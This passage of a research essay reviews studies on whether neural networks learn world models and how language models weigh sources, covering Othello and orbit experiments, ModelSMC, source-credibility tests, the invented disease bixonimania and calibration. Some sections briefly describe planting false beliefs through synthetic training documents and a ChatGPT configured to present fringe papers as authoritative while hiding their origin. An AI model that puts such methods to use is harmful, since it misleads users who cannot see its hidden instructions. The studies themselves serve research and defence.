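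Vafa and colleagues' tests on Othello suggest that networks may learn something other than the state of the board. They gave each possible board a random label, 0 or 1, trained a network on 100 labelled examples, and checked how it labelled other games. A network that relied on the board would give the same label to move sequences that led to the same board, and often give different labels to different boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer already trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no earlier Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84.

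The trained networks were especially likely to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one of the networks to draw the board, it often put discs in the wrong places, but the board it drew had the same legal moves as the real one. The network had been pretrained only to predict moves, and it had learned about as much of the board as it needed for that.

The same paper also reports a more favourable result. The researchers trained networks to identify which colour had more discs on the board. A transformer that had already learned to predict Othello moves got 96% right, against 75% for one with no earlier training, so learning to predict moves had taught it a good deal about the board. This fits with Li and colleagues' editing experiment, which showed that the network uses information about the board to choose moves. A network can use an imperfect representation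 of the board to choose moves and still rely on other patterns when it learns a new task.

### Bins, noise and a short memory

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argued that the orbit network failed because of three problems with how Vafa and colleagues had set it up.

The first was how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and treated every bin as a separate word. The network had to learn from the data that bin 3,500 was next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues probed the original network and found that it had learned only a rough map. When they plotted a circular orbit as the network represented it, it appeared as four blurred clouds. A network can't find a law that depends on distances if it can't measure them.

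Using fewer bins helped a great deal. In small tests on simple waves, the error in the map was roughly

0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the amount of training data. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map. With much larger amounts of data the improvement slowed, so more training might not have rescued the 7,000-bin network.

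Giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids the problem, but Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues explain why. To forecast a long path, the network has to treat its own predictions as observations, so a small early mistake grows until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off into space. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to cope with small errors in them. With this change, ordinary numbers worked better than bins at every amount of data they tried.

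The improved network still didn't use Newton's law. It had access to up to 100 past positions, and Liu and colleagues found that it was fitting an ellipse to them and continuing the curve, much as Kepler might have done. So they cut its memory to two positions. In Newton's physics two are enough, because over a short time step t

next position ≈ 2 × present position − previous position + acceleration × t²

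Suppose a planet was at (0.98, −0.20) and is now at (1, 0), with the sun at (0, 0). If it carried on in a straight line, it would next be at (1.02, 0.20). With a time step of 0.2 and an acceleration of 1 towards the sun, gravity pulls it back by 0.04, to (0.98, 0.20). A network given only the two earlier positions has to compute the pull of gravity to predict this position correctly.

Liu and colleagues used probes to see which quantities they could read from each network. A score of 1 means a perfect reading.

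| | Memory of 2 positions | Memory of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force of gravity | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Shape of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| Errors in long forecasts | larger | smaller |

The last row suggests that better prediction may not lead a network to the underlying law. The Keplerian network, which fits ellipses, made better forecasts because it could average out noise over many positions, so a developer choosing between the two networks on accuracy would pick it.

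The short-memory result is also less of a discovery than it may appear. The formula above can be rearranged to give the acceleration from three successive positions, so any network that accurately predicts the next position from the last two must have calculated something equivalent to the acceleration. Liu and colleagues supplied much of the insight themselves by deciding that older positions didn't matter. They also gave every sun the same mass. Vafa and colleagues' suns varied tenfold in mass, and the strength of a sun's pull can't be worked out from two positions, so the same fix would not work there unless the mass were supplied some other way.

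Together, the two papers show that a network can predict almost perfectly without learning the law behind its data, and that simple design choices can change which explanation it learns. Liu and colleagues looked for forces inside the network but did not repeat Vafa and colleagues' test of whether a network could use forces to solve a new problem.

An intervention would reveal more than either test. Suppose a passing rock knocks the planet into a new orbit. Two readings after the collision, a network with a short memory would have all the data it needed, while the ellipse-fitter would still be using 98 positions from the old orbit. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned the mechanism would perform better in situations unlike its training data.

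### From small networks to language models

These networks learned only from coordinates or lists of moves, whereas a large language model has been trained on many statements of Newton's laws and can write a program that applies them. The networks' failures show what a model can fail to learn from prediction, but they don't establish that a language model has the same gaps. Liu and colleagues' remedy doesn't easily apply to language models, since one limited to the last two words would be useless. Their point about bins may apply, because language models also receive numbers as separate chunks of text.

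Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with the true force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt called the forces "outcomes" and did not say what they were. The test covered five solar systems, and most of the predictions were poor.

It's hard to say what went wrong. All three models could certainly have stated Newton's law if asked. In the paper's example prompt, the planet ends up only about 5% closer to the sun than it started, and the force is about 11% stronger. Over such a small range, a straight line fits an inverse-square law to within a fraction of a percent. A model could have done well on that orbit without using any physics, so doing badly on it suggests that the model missed a simple trend or had trouble writing out 450 numbers.

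A few changes would make the test more useful on current models. Half the models would be told that the outcomes were forces and half would not, and all of them could write and run code. The orbits would be long and thin, so that a straight-line fit wouldn't work. If the models succeeded only when told that the numbers were forces, they would have learned the law but failed to recognise when it applied. That would be a serious weakness in a scientist, though a different one from not having learned the law. Some simulated worlds should also use an invented law, such as a force that falls with the cube of the distance, because a model trained on text about Newton can recall the real one.

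### When success requires a world model

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal model, because the world is its own best model and an agent can look at it directly. LeCun disagrees and would build a world model into the agent. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain conditions, an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must already contain a world model, however it was built or trained.

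Their agent lives in an environment with a finite number of states. It can see the state fully, it can get from any state to any other, and the rules never change. Someone gives it goals made up of as many as n steps, each of which it must complete before the next. It doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal in the set, it only has to succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. If P is the true probability that a certain action in a certain state has a certain result, then an observer can work out an estimate of P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

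√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose the result happens half the time, the agent succeeds half as often as the best agent would, and its goals have up to 101 steps. The estimate of the result's probability then lies between 40% and 60%. With 401 steps, it lies between 45% and 55%. Even an agent that often fails must therefore contain an accurate model if it does reasonably well at long enough tasks.

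The proof works by offering the agent choices. For example, an observer could offer a robot two goals involving a door that sticks. The robot can aim to see the door open more than 50 times in 100 pushes, or 50 times or fewer, and its first move shows which goal it has chosen. A capable robot chooses whichever is more likely. The observer then repeats the offer with 60, 70 and 80 in place of 50. If the robot switches goals at around 70, the door must open on about 70% of pushes, and the observer has learned this without touching the door or looking inside the robot.

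Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that thinks only one step ahead doesn't need a world model. To light a lamp with one of two buttons, the agent only has to know which button works more often. It makes the same choice whether the buttons work 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10%.

Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents did not meet the theorem's conditions, because each failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the environment's rules with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents could achieve longer goals.

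The theorem guarantees little about rare events. For a result with a probability of 1%, the permitted error is about 2 percentage points, given 101 steps and the same failure rate as before. An agent could therefore meet the condition while behaving as if the result never happened. That could be a serious gap in medicine, where a drug's rarest side effect may determine whether anyone should take it.

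The theorem also concerns new goals in a familiar environment. Suppose the temperature of a flask and the colour of the liquid in it always change together. An agent can use this pattern to plan without knowing which change causes the other. It would need to know that if somebody else added a dye. Richens and colleagues note that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the old one. Richens and Tom Everitt had earlier proved that an agent able to adapt to enough such changes must have learned a causal model.

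A real laboratory is not a finite, fully observable environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partially observable environments and to less general agents. A larger obstacle to applying the theorem to language models is that it requires a minimum success rate on a specified set of goals. OpenAI's success rates for its research agents, for example, are averages over tasks people chose, and nobody knows how often the best possible agent would have succeeded. The theorem does imply that an agent that can reliably achieve long, varied goals in an environment contains information about how that environment works. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan.

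### Finding out the rules by acting

The most direct test for language models is to put an agent in an unfamiliar environment and see whether it can work out the rules by acting. ARIA's hidden simulations do this for scientific experiments, and some games without instructions provide a similar test. A good score can mean different things depending on how the designers calculate it.

A hypothetical machine has ten switches and starts only when every switch is in the right position. There are 1,024 possible settings, so trying them blindly takes about 512 attempts on average. If a dial shows how many switches are right, an agent that understands it can flip one switch at a time, keep the changes that raise the reading, and start the machine in about a dozen attempts. Counting attempts distinguishes this agent from one that tries settings blindly, whereas recording only whether the machine started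 would give both full marks.

One of ARIA's benchmarks scores only the best of three attempts, which can more than double a result. An agent that solves 30% of environments on any one attempt would solve 66% within three independent attempts, but a scientist often can't tell which of the three attempts succeeded.

The designers could then ask the agent to predict the dial's reading for a setting it had never tried. They could also rewire two switches halfway through and see how quickly it detected the change. Both test the agent on new interventions, and an agent that had only found a winning sequence would fail them.

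An agent in such a test can write its theory of the rules as a program, run it and compare the results with what happens, so it doesn't have to keep the theory in its weights or its context.

### Theories written as programs

Scientists have long written their theories as simulators, programs that calculate how a system would behave if the theory were true. Anyone can see what such a program assumes, and can predict the effect of an intervention by changing a line and running it again. In *Teaching AI to build scientific models* (Anthropic, November 2026), three researchers whom Anthropic supports, Jakob Macke, Daniel Gedon and Stefan Wahl, discuss how AI is beginning to change the way scientists build and interpret such models. They had already developed a system called ModelSMC, which they and two colleagues describe in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (Wahl, Schenk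 and colleagues, 2026).

ModelSMC keeps a population of candidate simulators. In each round, a language model rewrites some of them, using earlier versions and comments on how they performed. The system then runs each new simulator many times and estimates how probable the real data would be if it were correct. Simulators that make the data more probable get more weight, and when a few hold most of the weight, the system copies those and drops the weakest.

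The system averages over each program's adjustable settings instead of choosing the best ones, which guards against programs that can be made to fit anything. Suppose one program has no settings and assigns the data a probability of 0.2. Another has a setting with 100 possible values, one of which gives the data a probability of 0.9 while the rest give zero. The second program's average is 0.009, so the first gets about 22 times as much weight.

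Wahl and colleagues tested ModelSMC on a published model of how the kidney regulates potassium. They replaced the part describing the hormone aldosterone with a constant, then used ModelSMC to find the missing mechanism from measurements of four diets at five points in time. In every run, ModelSMC gave most of the weight to a narrow group of mechanisms very similar to the one they had removed. This is a good result from 40 numbers, but the kidney model was published in 2022, so it may have been in the language model's training data.

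In a second test, they started from the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a standard account of how nerve cells fire, and asked for additions that would make it better fit recordings from ten real cells. In nine of ten runs, the highest-ranked addition involved a slow potassium current already known to biologists. Several programs combined it with a second current, but the data weren't enough to determine which one. Returning several candidates has an advantage over returning only one, because a researcher can see which question the next experiment should address.

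The advantage did not extend to accuracy. Wahl and colleagues also ran a stripped-down version in which the language model kept revising a single program. Its median score was better than the full system's on the kidney, the nerve cells and a simulated epidemic. They describe the methods' performance as comparable, and argue for the full version based on what it reveals about the alternatives.

A program's weight also measures only how it compares with the other programs. If one program makes the data 100 times more probable than its only rival does, it gets 99% of the weight, even if both are badly wrong. Wahl and colleagues therefore also directly compare the simulations with the real data.

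ModelSMC can only test theories that the language model proposes. When Wahl and colleagues replaced the language model with random draws from 20 ready-made candidates, the correct one came to dominate the population. They conclude that discovery is limited by the language model's ability to propose the right kind of model. Zahavy would expect the language model to fail at this when the right model needs a new physical premise. *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) takes a similar approach, in which a language model drafts several simulators and statistical comparison filters them, so it also depends on the drafts.

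With written simulators, a scientist needs a language model to propose a program that predicts the result of an experiment, rather than predict the result directly. Other software can reject most of the model's bad proposals, provided there is enough data to tell the programs apart.

### Simulators that learn from data

Some systems, such as a crowded street or a robot's hand folding a towel, are too complicated for anyone to write down their rules. A learned simulator is a neural network that predicts what will happen next from the present state and a chosen action, without being given written rules. Genie, which Zahavy suggests using to repeat Einstein's thought experiment, is one example. A language model could use such a simulator to try out an action before recommending it.

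But Vafa and colleagues' orbit network was a learned simulator too, although it had no actions to choose from, and its forecasts gave no sign that anything was missing. A language model that used it to forecast familiar orbits would get excellent results. If the model used it to calculate the force on a planet, it would get numbers that followed no sensible law, with nothing to mark them as less reliable than the forecasts.

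Building some known physics into the network can help. In 2023 Pablo Lemos and colleagues designed a network around Newton's laws of motion, trained it on orbital data, and recovered Newton's law of gravity from it. But researchers in a new field may not know what to build in.

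## Do language models give credible sources more weight?

Researchers in a new field usually start from other people's reports, which can influence a language model in two ways. During training, a report changes the model's weights, and the model may retain the claim but not who made it. After training, a user or a search tool can put a report into the model's context, often with the source's name. A model could handle reports well in one case and badly in the other.

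### Government offices, newspapers and strangers

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether naming a source changes which of two conflicting claims a model accepts. They made 7,440 pairs of tables about 373 invented people, buildings, products and other things. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. Because the subjects were invented, there was no right answer for a model to have learned in training. They gave the pairs to 13 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and made each model choose between the conflicting claims.

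The researchers first recorded the probability that a model gave each answer when neither table had a source. Then they attributed one table to, for example, a civil registry and the other to a social media user, and recorded the probabilities again. If the probability of the registry's answer rose from 50% to 62%, the model's preference for the registry was 12 percentage points. They showed every pair of tables in both orders, because models may favour an answer for its position.

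Overall, the models preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government sources and newspapers above both named people and social media users. Models also gave more weight to newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, but an academic title made little difference. These are reasonable defaults for someone who knows nothing else about the sources.

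The models did less well at abstaining. Schuster and colleagues left out the sources, so that nothing in the tables favoured either answer, and added the option "Can't be answered". Eight of the 13 models gave this option a probability below 10%.

### Three copies of one report

Repeating the weaker source's claim reversed the ranking. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against a conflicting claim from social media, and presented the social media claim in three ways:

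| Social media claim | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| The same table twice, from two users | 34 points |
| The same table twice, from one user | 30 points |
| One table, from two users | 6 points |

With either kind of repetition, all the models switched to the social media claim. When two users shared one table, the models still favored the government's claim. They responded mainly to how often the text appeared, and hardly at all to how many people vouched for it.

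The odds formula shows why this is a mistake. In the earlier example, a surprising claim has prior odds of 1 to 99, and each source has a likelihood ratio of 9. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 9 × 9 × 9 = 729, which gives 729 to 99, or about 88%. Three copies of one report multiply the odds by 9 only once, which gives 9 to 99, or about 8%, because the second and third copies add no evidence.

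Even a suspicion that the second source copied the first greatly weakens the evidence it adds. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it copied, and that otherwise it is independent and right 90% of the time. It would repeat a true claim with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, and a false one with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. Its likelihood ratio falls from 9 to about 1.7, so the second source raises the probability that the claim is true from 8% to only 14%, instead of 45%.

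The scientific literature contains many partial copies of the same results. A single experiment may appear in a preprint, a journal article, a press release and several reviews, and an agent that searches for the result may load all of them into its context. The agent may then mistake repetition for additional evidence, as people do. Schuster and colleagues point to psychological research showing that people rate a claim as more accurate after hearing it just once more.

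Repeated false claims can also make a model give wrong answers to questions it otherwise gets right. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found 995 questions that a version of Qwen3 answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, accuracy fell to 33.8%. In one test, the model read a conversation in which other agents gave a wrong answer. As more agents gave that answer, accuracy fell from 90% to 80% on facts where the model also answered related questions well, and from 76% to 60% where it did not. This could be a problem for a team of research agents built on the same model, since they are likely to make the same mistakes and then appear to confirm each other.

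### How much weight a source deserves

Preferring a government office to a stranger is only part of weighing credibility. The size of the preference should also depend on how accurate each source is. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, compared models with the odds formula, using multiple-choice questions with four options. They described a predictor that is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. When it names an option, the likelihood ratio is

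r / ((1 − r)/3) = 3r / (1 − r)

A predictor that is right 25% of the time is only guessing, and its ratio is 1. At 95% the ratio is 57, and at 5% it is about 0.16, so a model should move away from the predictor's suggestion. Changing the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should therefore make the odds on the suggested option about 361 times higher. In a small Qwen model the odds were typically only 4.3 times higher, and in a small Gemma model only 1.5 times. Both models moved towards the suggested option even when Guo and colleagues told them the predictor was never right.

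They also attributed suggestions to a professor, a friend and a dog. The professor had the most influence, but the dog had about as much as the friend. A "malicious actor trying to mislead you" had much less, though the average effect was still positive. Both models moved away from an option when a professor said it was wrong, but they didn't infer from a low accuracy figure that a suggestion was probably wrong.

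Post-training may contribute to this. Guo and colleagues trained a tiny network on an artificial task with one informative source and one useless one, then rewarded it equally for following either, and it learned to follow the useless source too. Human raters who prefer answers that agree with them could have a similar effect on a language model, though the experiment doesn't show that this happened to Qwen and Gemma.

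Models with around two billion weights are poor evidence about leading ones. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, tested larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 5,000 questions in five languages. They chose one wrong option for each question and told the model that someone had picked it. Among questions that a model had answered correctly without this claim, it switched to the wrong option 41.1% of the time when the claim was about "a subject expert" and 12.5% when it was about "most people". In other prompts, they described the source only by how often it was right:

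| Switched to the wrong option | Source right 20% of the time | Source right 50% of the time | Source right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Rarely switching answers doesn't show that GPT-5.4 did best, because the four models answered only 43% to 59% of the questions correctly without help. A source that really was right 90% of the time would be far more accurate than any of them, and a sensible reader would often follow it. Gemma 4 distinguished good sources from bad ones most clearly, and its 58.6% looks bad mainly because the researchers had made sure that the source was wrong. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3 took almost no account of the source's stated accuracy, although GPT-5.4 usually kept its own answer and Qwen3 switched more often. Ravikiran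 and Vohra accept that their results don't show how much a model should defer to a source.

A fairer test would use sources that are right as often as the prompt states, and score the models' final accuracy. It should also let the models reason before answering, which Ravikiran and Vohra did not do. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which may do better.

### Knowing an outlet's record and using it

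Readers often have to recall a source's record themselves, because nobody supplies it. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues tested this in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), using 132 real news outlets that earlier researchers had rated for reliability. They asked 13 models, the newest of them GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, such as the number of pupils per teacher in Haiti in 1984. Then they told the model that one of the outlets had reported a figure equal to the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three, and asked again.

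When two outlets presented the same distortion on the same question, models changed their answers more for the more reliable outlet only 51% or 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An outlet's popularity had about twice as much effect as its reliability, though both effects were tiny. Larger and newer models were better at distinguishing claims that would improve their answers from claims that would worsen them, but no better at distinguishing reliable outlets from unreliable ones.

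Part of this may be reasonable. A model that already has the correct answer shouldn't change it because a newspaper gives a figure three times higher, and GPT-5 kept 92% of its correct answers. But the models had information about the outlets that they didn't fully use. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had them rate each outlet before reconsidering, their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the experts' (1 would be perfect agreement). The models also changed their answers more for outlets they had rated highly (a correlation of 0.46).

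The models Schuster and colleagues tested ranked sources much better than this, probably because a name like "Civil Registry" shows what kind of source it is. But the models' answers about credibility did not always match their behaviour. Across 195 comparisons, asking directly which source was more credible usually produced a stronger preference in the same direction as the model's behaviour, but in 38 cases it produced the opposite preference.

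Telling a model to ignore an unreliable source may not be enough to stop the source from influencing its answer. *The SMeL Test* (2025) had models summarise two sources, with an instruction to ignore the unreliable one. When the pair was a Reddit post and an article from *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the *New York Times* or Wikipedia, the Reddit post still influenced between 57% and 87% of the summaries by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3. Another language model judged whether the post had influenced each summary.

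### Learning which sources to learn from

A language model may be trained on an encyclopedia and a conspiracy forum that make opposite claims about the same vaccine, and both change its parameters. In principle, it could still learn which source to trust, because accurate pages are more useful for predicting other text. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested this idea on a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

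They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases. One training example might state that "xyz" meant Cleopatra, and another might ask what xyz did and give the answer "queen". Each definition began with one of two random strings that served as tags. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the questions and answers, and definitions with the second never did. For example, if a definition with the second tag said that "abc" meant Socrates, the answers about abc described somebody else.

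Next, they trained the model on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, and no questions. Only the tag now indicated whether a definition was reliable. When they asked about the new aliases, the model answered better about those whose definitions had the previously accurate tag. It had learned more from the more reliable source, although nothing in the second stage rewarded it for doing so.

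The effect was small. It was stronger in larger models and when a tag was a more consistent guide to accuracy, and it disappeared when each tag was right half the time. When the researchers asked the model directly who an alias stood for, definitions with a third tag, which the model had never seen, worked better than those with the reliable tag. This is hard to explain if the model had simply learned to give the reliable tag more weight.

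Real sources are also harder to learn about than tags because a single source's reliability can vary. A newspaper may be excellent on elections but poor on nutrition, and a scientist may be reliable in general but less so when defending a favourite theory.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that models discount suspicious text during training. It reports training a Llama model on artificial documents that made false claims. Before this training, the model rated the documents on most topics as highly synthetic, often nearly as much as documents that began with a warning that they were synthetic. It still adopted their claims after training. The model hadn't necessarily recognised that the claims were false, since a machine-written document can be accurate. But its ability to spot suspicious documents when asked evidently didn't stop it from learning from them. Training makes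 the text more probable even if the model would rate it as synthetic.

A label can even give a false claim more authority. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained models on artificial documents about many invented facts, with each fact in a special tag at the start of its documents. They wanted the models to treat any new claim in that tag as if they had learned it in pretraining. This worked well in some tests and less well in others, and it worked better with more training facts. The method is meant for safety research, but it shows that a tag's influence depends on what it accompanied in training. Bengio and colleagues plan to tag every claim with its source. For that to work, models would have to learn from the tags how accurate each source is, and anyone else would have to be kept from writing the tags.

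### A disease with a made-up author

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania to see whether language models would repeat it. It supposedly came from the blue light of screens and caused sore eyes and discoloured eyelids. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that the team published two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers posted before peer review.

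They made the preprints easy to recognise as fakes. The lead author's name means roughly "the lying loser", and his university doesn't exist. The acknowledgements included colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and the Sideshow Bob Foundation was listed as a funder. At least one preprint contained the words "This entire paper is made up."

By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms matched it. Some of these answers were to questions that named bixonimania, and others were to questions about symptoms. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that when she described only the symptoms, the chatbot suggested bixonimania after she had ruled out conjunctivitis,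 allergies and other conditions it had suggested first.

She attributes the result mainly to training data, because developers train models on huge collections of web pages. A few weeks is a short time for a new page to reach a chatbot that way, so some of the chatbots may have found the hoax by searching the web. In that case, they failed in how they handled the text in their context. Their task would also have been unusually hard in one respect, because nobody had yet exposed the hoax and a search for the name would have found no one disputing it. But the text described itself as "made up", and a model that gave this any weight would not have treated bixonimania as real.

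Some scientists made the same mistake. They cited the preprints, and a paper in a peer-reviewed journal described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström thinks this made the disease look more real to language models. Anyone who had read the preprint would have known the disease wasn't real, so the citation only repeated the claim and added no evidence, even though it appeared in a journal.

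The preprint server has removed both papers, and after *Nature* asked about the article that cited them, the journal retracted it. Retractions pose a special problem for knowledge learned in training because they come after the paper and often appear in a separate notice. If a model finished training before the retraction, its training data can't include the notice. If it trained on both, it has to connect a short notice to a claim that many later papers may have repeated. This is possible, since Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model combined information from separate documents, but repetition favours the claim over the notice.

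A simpler solution is to check for retractions during retrieval. The scaffold can check each paper against a list of retractions before putting it into the context, and look for other papers that depend on it. The model then has to adjust its probabilities correctly. Suppose a claim had even odds, and a paper with a likelihood ratio of 9 raised its probability to 90%. If the journal retracts the paper because the data were invented, the likelihood ratio becomes 1 and the probability should return to 50%. It shouldn't fall further, because the retraction doesn't refute the claim.

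### Ten papers and a set of instructions

Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, showed how easily someone can choose a chatbot's sources in order to mislead. They used a ChatGPT feature that lets customers attach documents and instructions to a model, in this case GPT-5.1, without changing its weights. They made one version for gravitational waves and another for the fine-structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism. They attached ten papers to each version from viXra, a website for physics outside the mainstream. They instructed both versions to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that led back to viXra. Choosing the papers took about ten hours for each subject.

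Two physicists marked the answers out of ten. Ordinary ChatGPT mostly scored between 6 and 10, and the altered versions mostly between 0 and 2. For example, physicists know of no connection between the fine-structure constant and the most efficient way to pack spheres. Ordinary ChatGPT correctly said there was no theoretical basis for one, while an altered version derived the constant from sphere packing.

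The altered models followed their instructions, so their low marks don't show that GPT-5.1 can't recognise fringe physics. A physicist asked to summarise only those ten papers would have given similar answers. Users could still be misled, because they can't see the instructions and the fluent answers don't indicate their sources.

In another test, which reveals more about judgement, Collins and colleagues told several chatbots that LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10 solar masses, and asked for a paper about it. Neutron stars can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two of the chatbots identified this problem. None identified the other problem, that the system's waves would be too low in frequency for LIGO to detect. The models accepted an impossible observation from an unknown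 user who hadn't claimed to be a physicist. Collins would attribute this to the models' lack of experience among experts, though the limit on a neutron star's mass is in any textbook on the subject.

### Reporting a belief without correcting it

Scientists also need to record what someone believes without endorsing or correcting it. A historian of chemistry can write that Joseph Priestley believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning things were supposed to release, without being wrong about combustion.

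*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced 13,000 questions about belief, knowledge and fact. In one task, a user writes "I believe that" followed by a claim, then asks whether they believe it. The correct answer is always yes. The later journal version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, covers 24 models. GPT-4o was right 98.2% of the time when the user's belief was true and 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

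These figures suggest that the models can't separate whether someone made a claim from whether the claim is true, but Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, found a less serious explanation. They tested ten open-weight models and read the models' reasoning. Many answers began by checking whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, these answers were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for other answers.

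Nguyen and Salim then varied the instructions. With phrases such as "I believe" and "I think", models correctly confirmed 48.3% of false beliefs when given no instruction, 37.2% when told to check the facts, and 80.7% when told not to. So the models can often make the distinction, but tend to answer a different question from the one asked. Phrasing also mattered a lot. For example, the models did worse when the user only "vaguely remembered" the claim.

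Both studies tested questions about the user's own beliefs, which differ from questions about what a published paper concluded. The same tendency could still damage a literature review. If a model were asked what a 1990 paper found and reported what is now thought to be true, it would hide the disagreement the reviewer was looking for. Forbidding fact-checking throughout would be a poor solution, because the reviewer might next ask whether the paper was right. An agent could instead record each paper's claim first and then judge it.

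### Which repairs help

Researchers have tried to improve the weighing of sources at several stages:

| Repair | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Source tags in training (Krasheninnikov and colleagues) | Slightly more learning from the accurate source | Artificial data, and an odd result for new tags |
| Rating an outlet before reconsidering (Ashkinaze and colleagues) | Correlation between reliability and influence rose from about 0.03 to 0.09 | Still close to zero |
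| Warning against the source (Guo and colleagues) | Less influence from the source | The source still had clear influence |
| Fine-tuning against repetition (Schuster and colleagues) | Repetition effect fell by up to 79.2% | One small model, choosing between invented tables |

Fine-tuning had the largest effect. Schuster and colleagues trained a Gemma model with 4 billion weights so that its answers with a repeated table matched the original model's answers without the repetition. They trained it on newspapers and named people, then tested it on government offices and social media users, with a prompt about credibility added. In the test with the 79.2% reduction, repeating an unsourced claim moved the original model by 45.9 points and the fine-tuned model by 9.6. The fine-tuned model also kept most of the original's preference for the government table, which fell from 29.6 points to 21.5.

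This training made the model more consistent but not more accurate, because it taught the model to match its own earlier preferences. Afterwards, the model also distinguished less between two users who each supplied a table and two users named above a single table. That is an improvement if the second user copied the first, but it could be a drawback if the tables are independent. Two laboratories that separately measure the same melting point would also produce identical tables, and their agreement is good evidence. A model for scientific work would need training examples of both copied and independent tables, with enough information to tell them apart.

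Credibility-aware retrieval tries to deal with bad sources before a language model reads them. *TRACE* (2025) describes training a small language model to score the reliability of a web page's text from 0.1 to 1. The training and test sets used different sources, so the model couldn't just memorise which websites were good. This makes it useful for unfamiliar sites, but it ignores a familiar site's track record, which is the best evidence of its reliability. A carefully written fraudulent page would also score well. People can choose the documents instead, as in Google's test on superconductivity, but that requires sorting them by hand.

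None of these methods counts how many independent observations support a claim. A scaffold could estimate this by tracing each paper's citations and data to their origin, then give the model one entry per experiment instead of one per document. For bixonimania, the blog posts, preprints and journal article would all have led back to the same team in Gothenburg.

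## Do language models know how much they know?

Tracing a claim back to its experiments can show how much evidence supports it, but a language model also has to judge whether its own answer is likely to be right. That takes four abilities, and a model can have some without the others. The first is carrying an internal signal of likely error, as when a pharmacist who is asked for the maximum dose of a rarely used drug senses that her answer is shaky. The second is stating a confidence that matches its accuracy, as when she says she is 60% sure and is right about 60% of the time she says so. The third is abstaining when that confidence is low, as when she refuses to give a figure until she has looked it up. The fourth is predicting whether it will succeed at a task before trying it, as when she knows before anyone calls that she often gets children's doses wrong.

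Researchers mostly use two measures. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A discrimination of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### Early promise and a setback

In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had language models answer questions, then showed each model its own answer and asked whether the answer was true. The probability a model gave to "true" often matched the share of answers that were correct, especially in larger models. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they would know an answer before proposing one. The models predicted this fairly well, but their predictions were less well calibrated on new kinds of questions.

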